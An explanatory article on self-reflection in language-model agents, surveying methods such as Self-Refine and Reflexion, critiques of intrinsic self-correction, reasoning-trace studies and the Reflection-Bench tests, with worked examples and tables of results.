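# Self-reflection in language-model agents, and how improvement over repeated attempts is measured

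## What self-reflection is in a language-model agent

Self-reflection is a step in which a language model examines its own earlier output or behaviour to change what it does next. Developers build this step into programs that write code, search the web or operate other software, hoping that a program that has failed will do better when it tries again. The practice spread in 2023. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a core capability of agents, along with planning, memory and interaction. Researchers differ, however, on what the term covers.

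### Models, agents and attempts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that are adjusted in training and ordinarily stay fixed once the model is in use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and keeps nothing of the exchange. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because its software puts the earlier turns back into the next prompt. That prompt has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. To carry anything forward, a program must therefore store it as text and fit it into that window.

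A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task ends. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "harness" for the ordinary code around the model that assembles prompts, runs the tools the model requests and tracks the state of the task. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe the whole system as a control loop in which the agent stores an observation in memory, the model writes a plan and then an action, and the environment's response becomes input to the next round. An attempt, also called a trial or episode, is one complete run at a task, from reset to success or failure. Most self-reflection changes only the prompt. Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning, which is lost when the prompt is discarded, from permanent changes to the weights.

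Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a phone charger for under $20. The agent (1) opens a shop's website, (2) searches for chargers, (3) filters for the right plug, (4) sorts the results by customer rating and picks the top one, which costs $24, (5) puts it in the basket and (6) pays.

Reviewing this purchase has several distinct parts. Detection is noticing that something went wrong, in this case that the order is over budget. Localisation is finding where it went wrong, which is step 4. Diagnosis is explaining why, which is that the agent sorted by rating and never checked the price. Correction is producing something better, such as an order for a $17 charger. The agent can also draw a lesson for later tasks. "Compare the total with the budget before paying" would help again next week, when the user wants headphones.

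An agent can detect an error but fail to locate it, or locate it but fail to diagnose it. *BenchTrace* (2026), a test in which models review recordings of agents' runs, grades detection, localisation and diagnosis separately. To pass localisation, the number of steps that are both blamed by the model and truly at fault, divided by the number that are either, must be at least 0.6. In the charger example, a model that blamed steps 4 and 5 would score 0.5 and fail. Shopping tasks take few steps, which makes the faulty one easier for stronger models to find, but each step holds so much information that a precise diagnosis is hard. A wrong localisation can do more damage than a missed error, because the agent then explains a failure that did not matter and may carry that explanation into its next attempt.

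### Self-Refine: draft, critique, revise

Two procedures from 2023 set the pattern for most later work. In the simpler one, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave a single model three jobs by means of three prompts. One prompt asks for a draft. Another hands the draft back and asks for feedback, with worked examples that steer the model towards comments that name the faulty phrase or line and propose a change. The last asks for a revision in the light of the comments. Leaving out the fixed wording of the prompts, and writing x for the task, M for the model, y for a draft and fb for feedback, the loop is:

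y₀ = M(x)

fbₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

Every earlier draft and comment stays in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The process stops when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments. In one example, the draft is a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. In its feedback, the model identifies the loop as slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, which it then uses in the revision. The model receives no external feedback, such as test results, error messages or rewards. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

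Self-Refine beat single drafts from the same models by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time, but the gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, judges' preference for the dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the score for sentences that had to include up to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45. The score on mathematical word problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to a failure to detect errors, since ChatGPT responded that everything looked good on 94% of the problems. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. A true verdict that is given to the model or used to decide when it stops revising is called an oracle label. A result that depends on oracle labels shows less about the model's ability to notice its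 own errors.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether the extra drafts alone could explain the improvement. They had ChatGPT write four independent drafts, and human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. They also read 35 failures from code optimisation and mathematics by hand. In 33% the feedback misplaced the error, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% did the model revise badly after good feedback. However, in a third of 35 successes, the model had followed feedback that was partly wrong. Since a model can improve its output without diagnosing the error correctly, a rising score is weak evidence that it understood what had gone wrong.

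### Reflexion: fail, write a note, start again

Self-Refine improves a single output. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built their loop around whole attempts, and it runs as follows.

1. An actor, the language model that chooses actions, makes an attempt.
2. An evaluator scores it. Depending on the task this is a hand-written rule, a set of software tests, a comparison with the right answer or another call to a language model.
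3. After a failure, a language model receives the log of the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The harness stores the reflection, keeping only the last one to three.
5. The environment resets and the actor tries again, with the stored reflections in its prompt.

Shinn and colleagues called this verbal reinforcement, because the reward leads to a paragraph of text instead of a change in the weights, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. For the charger, the paragraph might read: "I sorted by rating and did not look at the price. Next time I will filter for items under $20 first." The simulated shop then returns to its initial state, which most real shops can't do, and the agent starts over.

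The best-known result comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. The environment signals only when a task is complete, so the evaluator was a crude rule that stopped an attempt if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 consecutive attempts, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of 134 tasks. The comparison agent also reset and tried again but wrote no reflections, which is called a memory-free retry. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and ended 22 points behind.

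One printed pair of attempts illustrates the loop. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the agent found both objects on desk 1, took the mug, went to desk 2, where there was no lamp, and twice tried to switch one on. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it finished in three actions by going to desk 1, taking the mug and using the lamp. Its stated plan was still to find the mug first and the lamp second, so the improvement seems to have come from knowing the lamp's location, with little contribution from the diagnosis.

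On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Reflexion gained about 20 points. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one (an oracle label), and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so reflection could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Another comparison supplied the relevant passages to test reasoning alone. There, written reflections raised the score by 8 points more than just showing the model its previous attempt.

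In programming the model wrote its own tests, up to six per problem, and used them as the evaluator. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Reflexion reached 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 answering once. On a similar set, MBPP, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The tests explain the difference: wrong programs made up 16% of those that passed the model's tests on MBPP, and about 1% on HumanEval, and a program that passes ends the loop. Shinn and colleagues then took the procedure apart on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

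| Procedure | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer, no loop | 60% |
| Tests, no written reflection | 60% |
| Written reflection, no tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

The agent damaged working code when it had no tests, because it could not tell when a program was already right. Without reflections, it learned that a program had failed but did not use this to repair it. These results are useful, although a difference of 8 points on 50 problems is four programs.

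Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 shopping requests in WebShop, a simulated online store, and stopped after four attempts because the agent had not improved and its reflections were unhelpful. They attributed this to the agent's failure to come up with the varied search queries the task requires. An agent that overspends on a charger is doing the kind of task on which Reflexion failed. Other researchers have since retested Reflexion's gains in other settings, and van Duijn and colleagues report the criticism that some studies of self-reflection used labels that revealed the answer.

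### Reflection inside a reasoning trace

Both loops depend on a harness that stops the model and prompts it to review its work. Reasoning models do something similar unprompted. Before they answer, they write a long reasoning trace, in which they often return to earlier steps. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced the o1 model, attributed this to reinforcement learning, through which the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and no examples of how to reason. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its traces grew longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became frequent. In a trace from that period, the model squares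 both sides of an equation twice, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the underlying model already produced reflective phrases on 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning, so Guo and colleagues' description of reflection as emerging from training is too strong. Training made these phrases more common, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

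*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines reflection as whatever a model writes between one candidate answer and the next, which makes reflections countable. Across eight reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar result for rechecks of intermediate steps, 85–95% of which confirmed the step. These percentages need careful interpretation because they count both correct confirmations and missed errors.

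In the charger example, an agent reflecting this way would write "Wait, $24 is over the budget" before paying. No attempt has failed, so nothing needs resetting. But the lesson is lost when the trace is discarded, unless the harness saves it.

Training can also teach a model to recover from errors. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, collected failed runs in simulated environments whose tools sometimes returned errors. They rewound each run to just before its first wrong step, gave the model a written rule for recovering, and kept the continuations that completed the task. They then removed the rule from these examples and trained the model on them, so that it would learn to recover without being given the rule. They argue that in Reflexion and Self-Refine the critic is the same model that failed, so it rarely contradicts a tool result that looks well formed but is wrong.

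### Three questions in one word

The "self" in self-reflection is a loose description, since the procedure would still work if a different model wrote the notes. Van Duijn and colleagues call the term somewhat anthropomorphic and leave open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting. In ALFWorld, a 30-action limit was used to detect many of the failed attempts.

Suppose the agent's note on the charger reads "I overlooked the price." That may be all the advice the agent needs for the next attempt, but it could still be false as a description of the model. The price was on the page, and so in the prompt. The network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, may have held no usable information about the price when the agent chose, or they may have represented $24 clearly and the high rating outweighed it. The log of actions is the same in either case,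 and a model working from the log could write the same sentence.

The term "reflection" combines three separate questions: whether the agent notices its errors, whether it learns from them, and whether it observes itself or only the record of what it did. For example, an agent that catches every overspend at checkout but picks the same over-budget $24 charger the next morning notices its errors without learning from them.

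Researchers describe self-reflection in three ways. The most modest view is that it is error checking followed by another try, so its value depends on what the check adds. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that a model shown only its own answer gets no conflicting information and in effect generates a new answer from scratch. A second view is that self-reflection is a learning cycle, in which an agent predicts, acts, compares the outcome with the prediction and revises its beliefs. The most ambitious view is that self-reflection can include real observation of the model's own internal states, in which case a statement like "I overlooked the price" would sometimes be a report of what happened inside the model rather than a guess.

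## The view that reflection is error checking and another try

People who take the deflationary view of self-reflection agree that the loop can raise scores, but they attribute the improvement to a reliable check, usually one from outside the model, or simply to having more than one attempt. They think the self-criticism written between attempts contributes little.

### Rereading adds no information

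Suppose a model answers a question and then reads its own answer. It computed that answer from the question and its weights, with some randomness in the choice of words. The draft therefore cannot contain a clue to the right answer that the question and the weights did not already contain. In symbols, let x be the question, θ the weights, y* the right answer and ŷ₁ the model's first answer. Then:

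I(y*; ŷ₁ | x, θ) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another, for an observer who already has x and θ. It is zero because the randomness in ŷ₁ is unrelated to y*. When the model computes a second answer from x, θ and ŷ₁, it therefore has no more information about y* than it had before. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* concludes that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer this way.

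In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the same doubt by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. They reasoned that a well-designed prompt already draws out the model's best answer, so a request for criticism only adds to the prompt and may lead the model away from that answer.

### Judging may be as hard as producing

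A common reply is that a model may recognise a mistake it could not avoid, since checking an answer is easier than finding one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) objected that this comparison comes from the theory of algorithms, and that if a language model does something closer to approximate retrieval from its training data, there is no reason to expect it to check solutions more reliably than it produces them.

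They tested GPT-4 on 100 instances each of four kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must have different colours. Blocksworld requires a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it in a separate call and tried again with the whole history in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an exact program checked the answers. Either the program named the first error, or GPT-4 started afresh from the original prompt, up to 15 times, until an answer passed.

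| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker names the error | Exact checker, fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four puzzles. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and was left with worse ones when its rounds ran out. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression came to 24 and still marked it wrong. The exact checker brought large gains, and most of them remained when GPT-4 made fresh tries instead, which led Stechly and colleagues to describe the model as mainly a generator of ideas. Blocksworld does not fit that description, because GPT-4's own checks helped there, and naming the first faulty move raised the score well above that of fresh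 tries.

### With and without the right answer

Huang and colleagues took benchmarks on which others had reported large gains from self-correction and removed the oracle labels. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems, 1,221 multiple-choice commonsense questions, and 100 HotpotQA questions that the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all of them, while the other models answered random samples of 200 from the two larger sets. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for at most two rounds. With oracle labels, the program stopped revising as soon as an answer was right, whereas without them the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

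| Model and test | First answer | Revised with oracle labels | Revised without, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the labels and fell without them. The labels keep the model from revising right answers. On multiple-choice questions, they also let it improve by elimination. Stechly and colleagues point out that a guesser who never repeats a rejected option will eventually pick the right one. Without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on 74.7% of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

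There is stronger evidence that review brings no gain than there is for how much harm it does. The prompt for reviewing mathematics answers told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried three more neutral prompts. With these, GPT-4-Turbo's final mathematics score was only 0.5 to 1.5 points below its first, a difference of one to three questions in 200. Llama-2, a weaker model, still lost more than 20 points with each prompt.

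Revision also uses extra calls to the model, which could instead generate fresh answers. Huang and colleagues compared these two uses of calls for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. A single answer from GPT-3.5 was right on 76.7% of the mathematics problems. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine answers and reached 83.0%, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Debate differs from self-reflection because each copy also sees the other copies' answers, which should, if anything, have helped it.

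One Self-Refine task was to write a text that included up to 30 given concepts. Only the feedback prompt clearly included the requirement that all the concepts appear; the prompt for the first draft did not. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, up from 53.0%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Part of the gain that Madaan and colleagues had credited to self-feedback therefore came from clearer instructions.

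*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned such objections into a standard for judging the whole literature up to May 2024. It separated three questions that researchers had often treated as one: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. For the first two questions, the first answer has to be a serious effort. A system that uses a search engine only to check its answer does not meet this condition, because it could have searched before answering.

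By this standard, they found no study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. They concluded that the bottleneck was feedback, since models could revise well once they had reliable criticism. They accepted self-correction that relied on test results or error messages, or that came from models trained for it, often on more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues also made an exception for tasks that are clearly easier to check than to do. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. Their other example, the Game of 24, is less convincing. They expected self-correction to work there because it is easy to see whether an expression equals 24, but a check that is easy for a calculator may not be easy for a language model. In Stechly and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of the correct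 expressions.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

These experiments prompted older models to review finished answers. Reasoning models, which go back over their work unprompted, are a harder test for the deflationary view. In October 2025 Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight such models. The models had from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, and from three other problem sets, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500.

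Another language model marked each line that contained a candidate answer, and human readers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. Kang and colleagues then compared each candidate with the next and found that over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. The models also reflected most on the easiest problems, where they least needed to. Qwen3-8B produced about seven candidates per problem on Math500, the easiest set, and fewer than four on AIME 2025.

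The average gain is small, but the gains varied widely between sets. Between its first candidate and its final answer, Qwen3-8B gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024, but on Math500 it rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which removed two thirds of its errors. Some of these gains may come from formatting. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found only five failed answers that DeepSeek-R1 corrected by checking after it had answered, and all five corrections were formatting changes.

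*FoE* (2026) reports that when a model's first solution was wrong, 75% to 83% of its later ones were wrong too. In the worst case, later solutions overturned a correct first one 18.8% of the time. In Kang and colleagues' data, by contrast, all eight models did better on average when they continued.

Kang and colleagues also tried cutting reflection short. One small model detected candidate answers in Qwen3-8B's trace, and another estimated from the question alone whether more reflection was likely to help. The program ended the trace at the third candidate if more reflection seemed likely to help, and at the first otherwise. This saved 24.5% of the tokens (the pieces of words that a model generates) and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. That loss may be acceptable for a low-cost chatbot, but it means about a fifth more wrong answers, so the text that the program cut had been contributing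 to accuracy.

This method also misses much of a model's checking, because it counts only what comes after a candidate answer as reflection. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, divided 1,260 traces from five models into small steps and mapped the relations between them. The traces contained an average of 19.1 checks on recent steps and 6.1 checks on the final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be valid and to lead to a correct final answer.

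*Self-Verification Dilemma* suggests that only 5–15% of such checks correct anything. At that rate, 19 checks per trace would yield about one to three corrections. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different models and definitions. Still, much useful correction seems to happen before the first candidate answer, and Kang and colleagues count it as part of the first try.

### The same kind of mistake again

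*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, on a task with a few explicit rules and countless acceptable answers, unlike most mathematics problems, which have one right answer. The models had to write four new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In one of the test's items, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

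Each new item had to be clear, have a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, require only simple mathematics, and not copy an item already in the test. The models invented items in half of the 64 sessions and looked for existing trick questions in the other half. Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any of them objected.

The model then explained why items had failed and wrote advice for itself as keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It made a new attempt with each type of advice, and another with only a request to replace the failed items.

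The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It rose from 17.2% to 28.1% for invented items and from 28.9% to 60.2% for found ones. The scoring made a rise almost certain, because valid items stayed in the total and only failed ones got another try. Retrying every failed item once at the original 23% success rate would alone have raised the total to about 41% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23).

The same calculation gives 31% for invented items, slightly more than the models achieved, and 49% for found items, clearly less than they achieved. Luck on a second draw could therefore explain the gain on invented items but not all of the gain on found ones. Simply asking the models to try again worked about as well as keywords or instructions, though explanations did somewhat better on average.

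Weatherhead and colleagues then examined the 567 second attempts that failed and found that 484 of them, or 85.36%, failed in the same way as the original item. That percentage excludes second attempts that succeeded. Some kinds of failure, such as copying a known item, were so common that two failures would often match by chance. When Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the failures at random, 74.69% still matched, so the models repeated their failures about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts. The failure labels are also somewhat uncertain, because human coders agreed only moderately with the automatic judges.

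In one example, o4-mini picked a riddle about fast-growing lily pads. Its reasoning mentioned the rule against using items from the test but wrongly stated that this riddle was not one of them. On the second attempt, it chose the same riddle and gave the same justification. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, models can list the original test items when asked, so o4-mini probably had the relevant knowledge but did not use it to check its choice.

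### Where the argument depends on missing feedback

Rereading adds no information, but a model may still work out something new from the information it already has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains that computation cannot add information about the outside world to what its inputs contain, but more computation can make more of that information accessible. For example, the number 8,633 completely determines its two prime factors, but finding 89 and 97 takes work. A model that first proposes 79 and 109 can multiply them, get 8,611, detect the error and try again without outside help.

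Huang and colleagues' own results also suggest that improvement does not require new information. A majority vote among nine answers raised accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2% using nothing from outside the model. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, human annotators saw only a question and an earlier answer, as the models did, and their average accuracy on a multiple-choice test still rose from 83% to 88%.

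The deflationary view is therefore better supported as an empirical claim that the models in these experiments judged and repaired their answers too poorly to benefit from reviewing them. This may or may not be true of models trained to correct themselves.

The theoretical argument often does not apply to agents, because acting gives them information that was not in the prompt when they chose the action. For example, an agent that runs a program gets an error message, and the ALFWorld agent learned on its first attempt where the lamp was. Kamoi and colleagues therefore count Reflexion's results in games and programming as fair tests of correction with outside information, and object only to its use of oracle labels on HotpotQA.

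A defender of this view can still argue that the improvement comes from the feedback, and that the written reflection adds little to a plain retry. Stechly and colleagues' results with fresh attempts support this on three puzzles, but the Blocksworld results count against it. Testing the view for agents requires comparing reflection with retries that keep no memory of earlier attempts.

Models improve when they are trained on traces full of reflection, which is odd if most reflection changes nothing. Kang and colleagues investigated this with traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut the traces after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth, making six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set with the longest traces covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the shortest. Even so, two small models trained on traces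 from Qwen3-8B scored about 4 points higher with the longest traces than with the shortest.

Nearly all of this gain came from the first candidate answer, which contributed 3.75 points, while later reflection contributed 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the first answer contributed 2.65 points and later reflection 1.15. Kang and colleagues also varied the share of training problems whose traces went from a wrong answer to a right one, from none to all. This made no clear difference, and the trained models still followed a wrong candidate with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time.

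One suggested explanation is that long traces expose a model to several routes to the same answer. The models might instead have learned to do their checking earlier, but this is less likely because their first answers took no more tokens than before. In either case, reflection can be useful training material even when it corrects nothing in its own trace. This also partly answers Huang and colleagues' question about why a capable model does not answer correctly at once, since after such training it more often does. A low rate of visible corrections is therefore weak evidence that reflection has done nothing for a model, because some of the benefit may already be in its first answer.

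## The view that reflection is a cycle of prediction and learning

In a second view, self-reflection is a cycle of prediction and learning, and noticing an error is one step in it. An agent can notice an error only if it has first made a prediction, and it will repeat the error unless it then updates that prediction. People who hold this view judge an agent mainly by how its behaviour changes over many rounds, and they treat whether a second answer beats the first as only a small part of the evidence.

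Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Bench*, give the most detailed version. They draw on theories in cognitive science according to which a brain constantly predicts what will happen and adjusts its model of the world when a prediction fails. They call this cycle reflection, and the capacity behind it epistemic agency, meaning the ability to build, adapt and monitor beliefs about a changing environment. An agent that bought the $24 charger would go through the cycle like this:

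1. Prediction: it expects the top-rated charger to suit the user.
2. Decision-making: it sorts by rating and buys the first item.
3. Perception: it registers that the total is over the budget, which it did not expect.
4. Memory: it recalls that it sorted by rating and never compared prices.
5. Counterfactual thinking: it works out that a price filter would have led to the $17 charger.
6. Belief updating: it stops assuming that highly rated items fit the budget.
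7. Meta-reflection: after a month of shopping, it finds that it overspends whenever it searches before setting a price limit, and begins to set the limit first.

Meta-reflection means finding a pattern across many rounds of prediction, action and feedback, and acting on it before the next error. The other six steps can all happen within a single round.

The model's weights stay fixed, so any learning has to come from the prompt, where the results of earlier rounds accumulate. Li and colleagues attribute the learning largely to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A "belief" in their experiments is therefore only the odds that a model's choices imply.

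### Seven functions and seven tests

Li and colleagues matched the steps with tests, most of which were adapted from psychology experiments on people. The model gets short messages, makes a choice, receives the result and chooses again, with the whole history in its prompt.

| Function | Test | What the model has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Weather prediction | Learn how two sensor readings affect tomorrow's weather | 85.4 |
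| Decision-making | Wisconsin card sorting | Match cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | 81.3 |
| Perception | Oddball | Comment on eight sentences, one of which does not belong | 60.0 |
| Memory | 2-back | Judge whether each letter matches the one two steps earlier | 100 |
| Counterfactual thinking | Double-choice Iowa gambling | Pick one of four decks, see the result, then keep or change the pick | 80.8 |
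| Belief updating | Probabilistic reversal | Choose between two options whose odds of reward swap halfway | 78.9 |
| Meta-reflection | Meta-bandit | Choose between two options when the reward moves at fixed intervals | No model succeeded |

In one oddball item, seven sentences describe the Great Wall of China and one states that bananas are rich in potassium. The model is told only to make short comments, and it scores well if it points out that the sentence about bananas is out of place.

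Two of the tests, weather prediction and probabilistic reversal, compare the odds implied by a model's choices with the true odds. The score is:

Score = (1 − MAE / MAE_max) × 100

MAE is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the implied and the true probabilities, and MAE_max is the largest gap possible. In the weather test, one sensor reading means tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's with probability 0.9, and the other means it will change with probability 0.9. If a model ignores the sensors and always predicts the same weather as today, its implied probabilities are off by 0.1 under one reading and 0.9 under the other, an average of 0.5. MAE_max is 0.9, so the score is (1 − 0.5/0.9) × 100, or about 44. Several models scored within half a point of this, and Li and colleagues found models that predicted from today's weather alone.

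Under this formula, a model that has learned both patterns and always predicts the more likely weather scores about 89, because its choices imply a probability of 1 when the true probability is 0.9. To score 100, it would have to predict the less likely weather a tenth of the time, which would make its forecasts worse. The top score of 85.4 is therefore close to the best a sensible forecaster could get.

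### How 16 models did

Li and colleagues tested 16 models current around the end of 2024, including o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They used up to three prompts with each model, which allowed only the answer, set no format, or requested step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 44 combinations of model and prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had the highest average, 68.78, followed by o1-preview at 66.57 and DeepSeek-R1 at 64.56. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, stayed below 50. These averages exclude the meta-bandit, which every model failed.

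Claude had the run with the highest average score, but that run scored only 57.6 on the reversal learning test, barely above the 56.5 that random choices averaged. Li and colleagues simulated a million random players on five of the tests and set a threshold for each test that only 5% of them passed. No model passed all five thresholds. The only runs that passed the weather prediction threshold, by Claude and DeepSeek-R1, missed the one for reversal learning.

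The card test produced the clearest failure to let go of an old belief. The hidden rule changed every 12 trials, and the models were right this often on average:

| Trials | 1–12 | 13–24 | 25–36 | 37–48 | 49–60 | 61–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Shape | Colour | Number | Shape | Colour | Number |
| Correct | 80% | 44% | 26% | 76% | 47% | 45% |

Most models learned to sort by shape and kept doing so after the rule changed, despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Li and colleagues call this the "shape sink". The recovery in the fourth block fits this explanation, since a model that never stopped sorting by shape would be right again as soon as that rule returned. Even o1-preview and Claude, which tied for the top score, did markedly worse in the third block.

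Some of the drop may have another cause. In the prompt that Li and colleagues print, two of the four cards on the desk have the number 1 and none has the number 3. If the models were shown these cards, some cards had two matches by number and others had none. This could have lowered the scores under the number rule, but it does not explain the fall to 44% when the rule changed to colour.

Telling models to answer without reasoning also lowered performance for Claude, from 81.3 to 47.9, and for GPT-4o, from 68.8 to 48.6. The result for o1-preview, which reasons before answering even when told not to, stayed at about 81. A model that can't reason through which rules the feedback has excluded may repeat the last pattern that worked.

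In the reversal test, one option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 20 of the 40 trials. Five combinations of model and prompt scored below 50, and all five kept choosing the previously better option after the swap. Two of the five used o1-mini, a reasoning model, while the best score came from Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Most models followed a simple strategy psychologists call win-stay, lose-switch, in which they repeated a choice that was rewarded and abandoned one that was not.

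The oddball results fit poorly with the idea of a single cycle. If perceiving a surprise sets off the later steps, a model that perceives surprises poorly should also do poorly at those steps. Yet o1-preview scored only 25 to 27 on the oddball test, among the lowest results, and came second overall. It may have detected the stray sentences without mentioning them, in which case the test measures how readily a model comments on surprises. Or the seven functions may be separate skills in a language model, even if they are connected in people.

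### What noticing every error cannot do

The meta-bandit test takes its name from the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The model chooses between a left arm and a right arm. One pays 1 and the other pays 0, with no randomness. In the easier setting, the paying arm changes every two trials, for 20 blocks:

left, left, right, right, left, left, right, right, …

An agent that notices every error and switches at once collects the reward on trials 1 and 2 if its first guess is right. On trial 3 the reward has moved, so the agent loses and switches. It wins on trial 4, stays, and loses on trial 5 because the reward has moved again. In every block after the first, it loses once and wins once, for a total of 2 + 19 = 21 rewards out of 40. If its first guess is wrong, it gets 20.

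An agent that pressed the left arm on every trial would also get 20. Perfect detection with immediate correction therefore earns at most one more reward than learning nothing. This is because an agent following win-stay, lose-switch always chooses the arm that was rewarded on the previous trial. Its choices follow the correct sequence one trial late, so when the correct arm flips every two trials, half of them are wrong.

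An agent that learns the pattern can switch before it loses. It must see a few flips first, so it cannot be perfect from the start. If it loses at the first three flips and at none of the later ones, it scores 37 out of 40.

For B blocks of n trials, the agent that only reacts gets Bn − (B − 1) rewards if its first guess is right, because it loses once at each flip:

| Trials between flips | Total trials | Always presses one arm | Switches after every error | Knows the pattern throughout |
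|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 21 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 41 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 61 | 80 |

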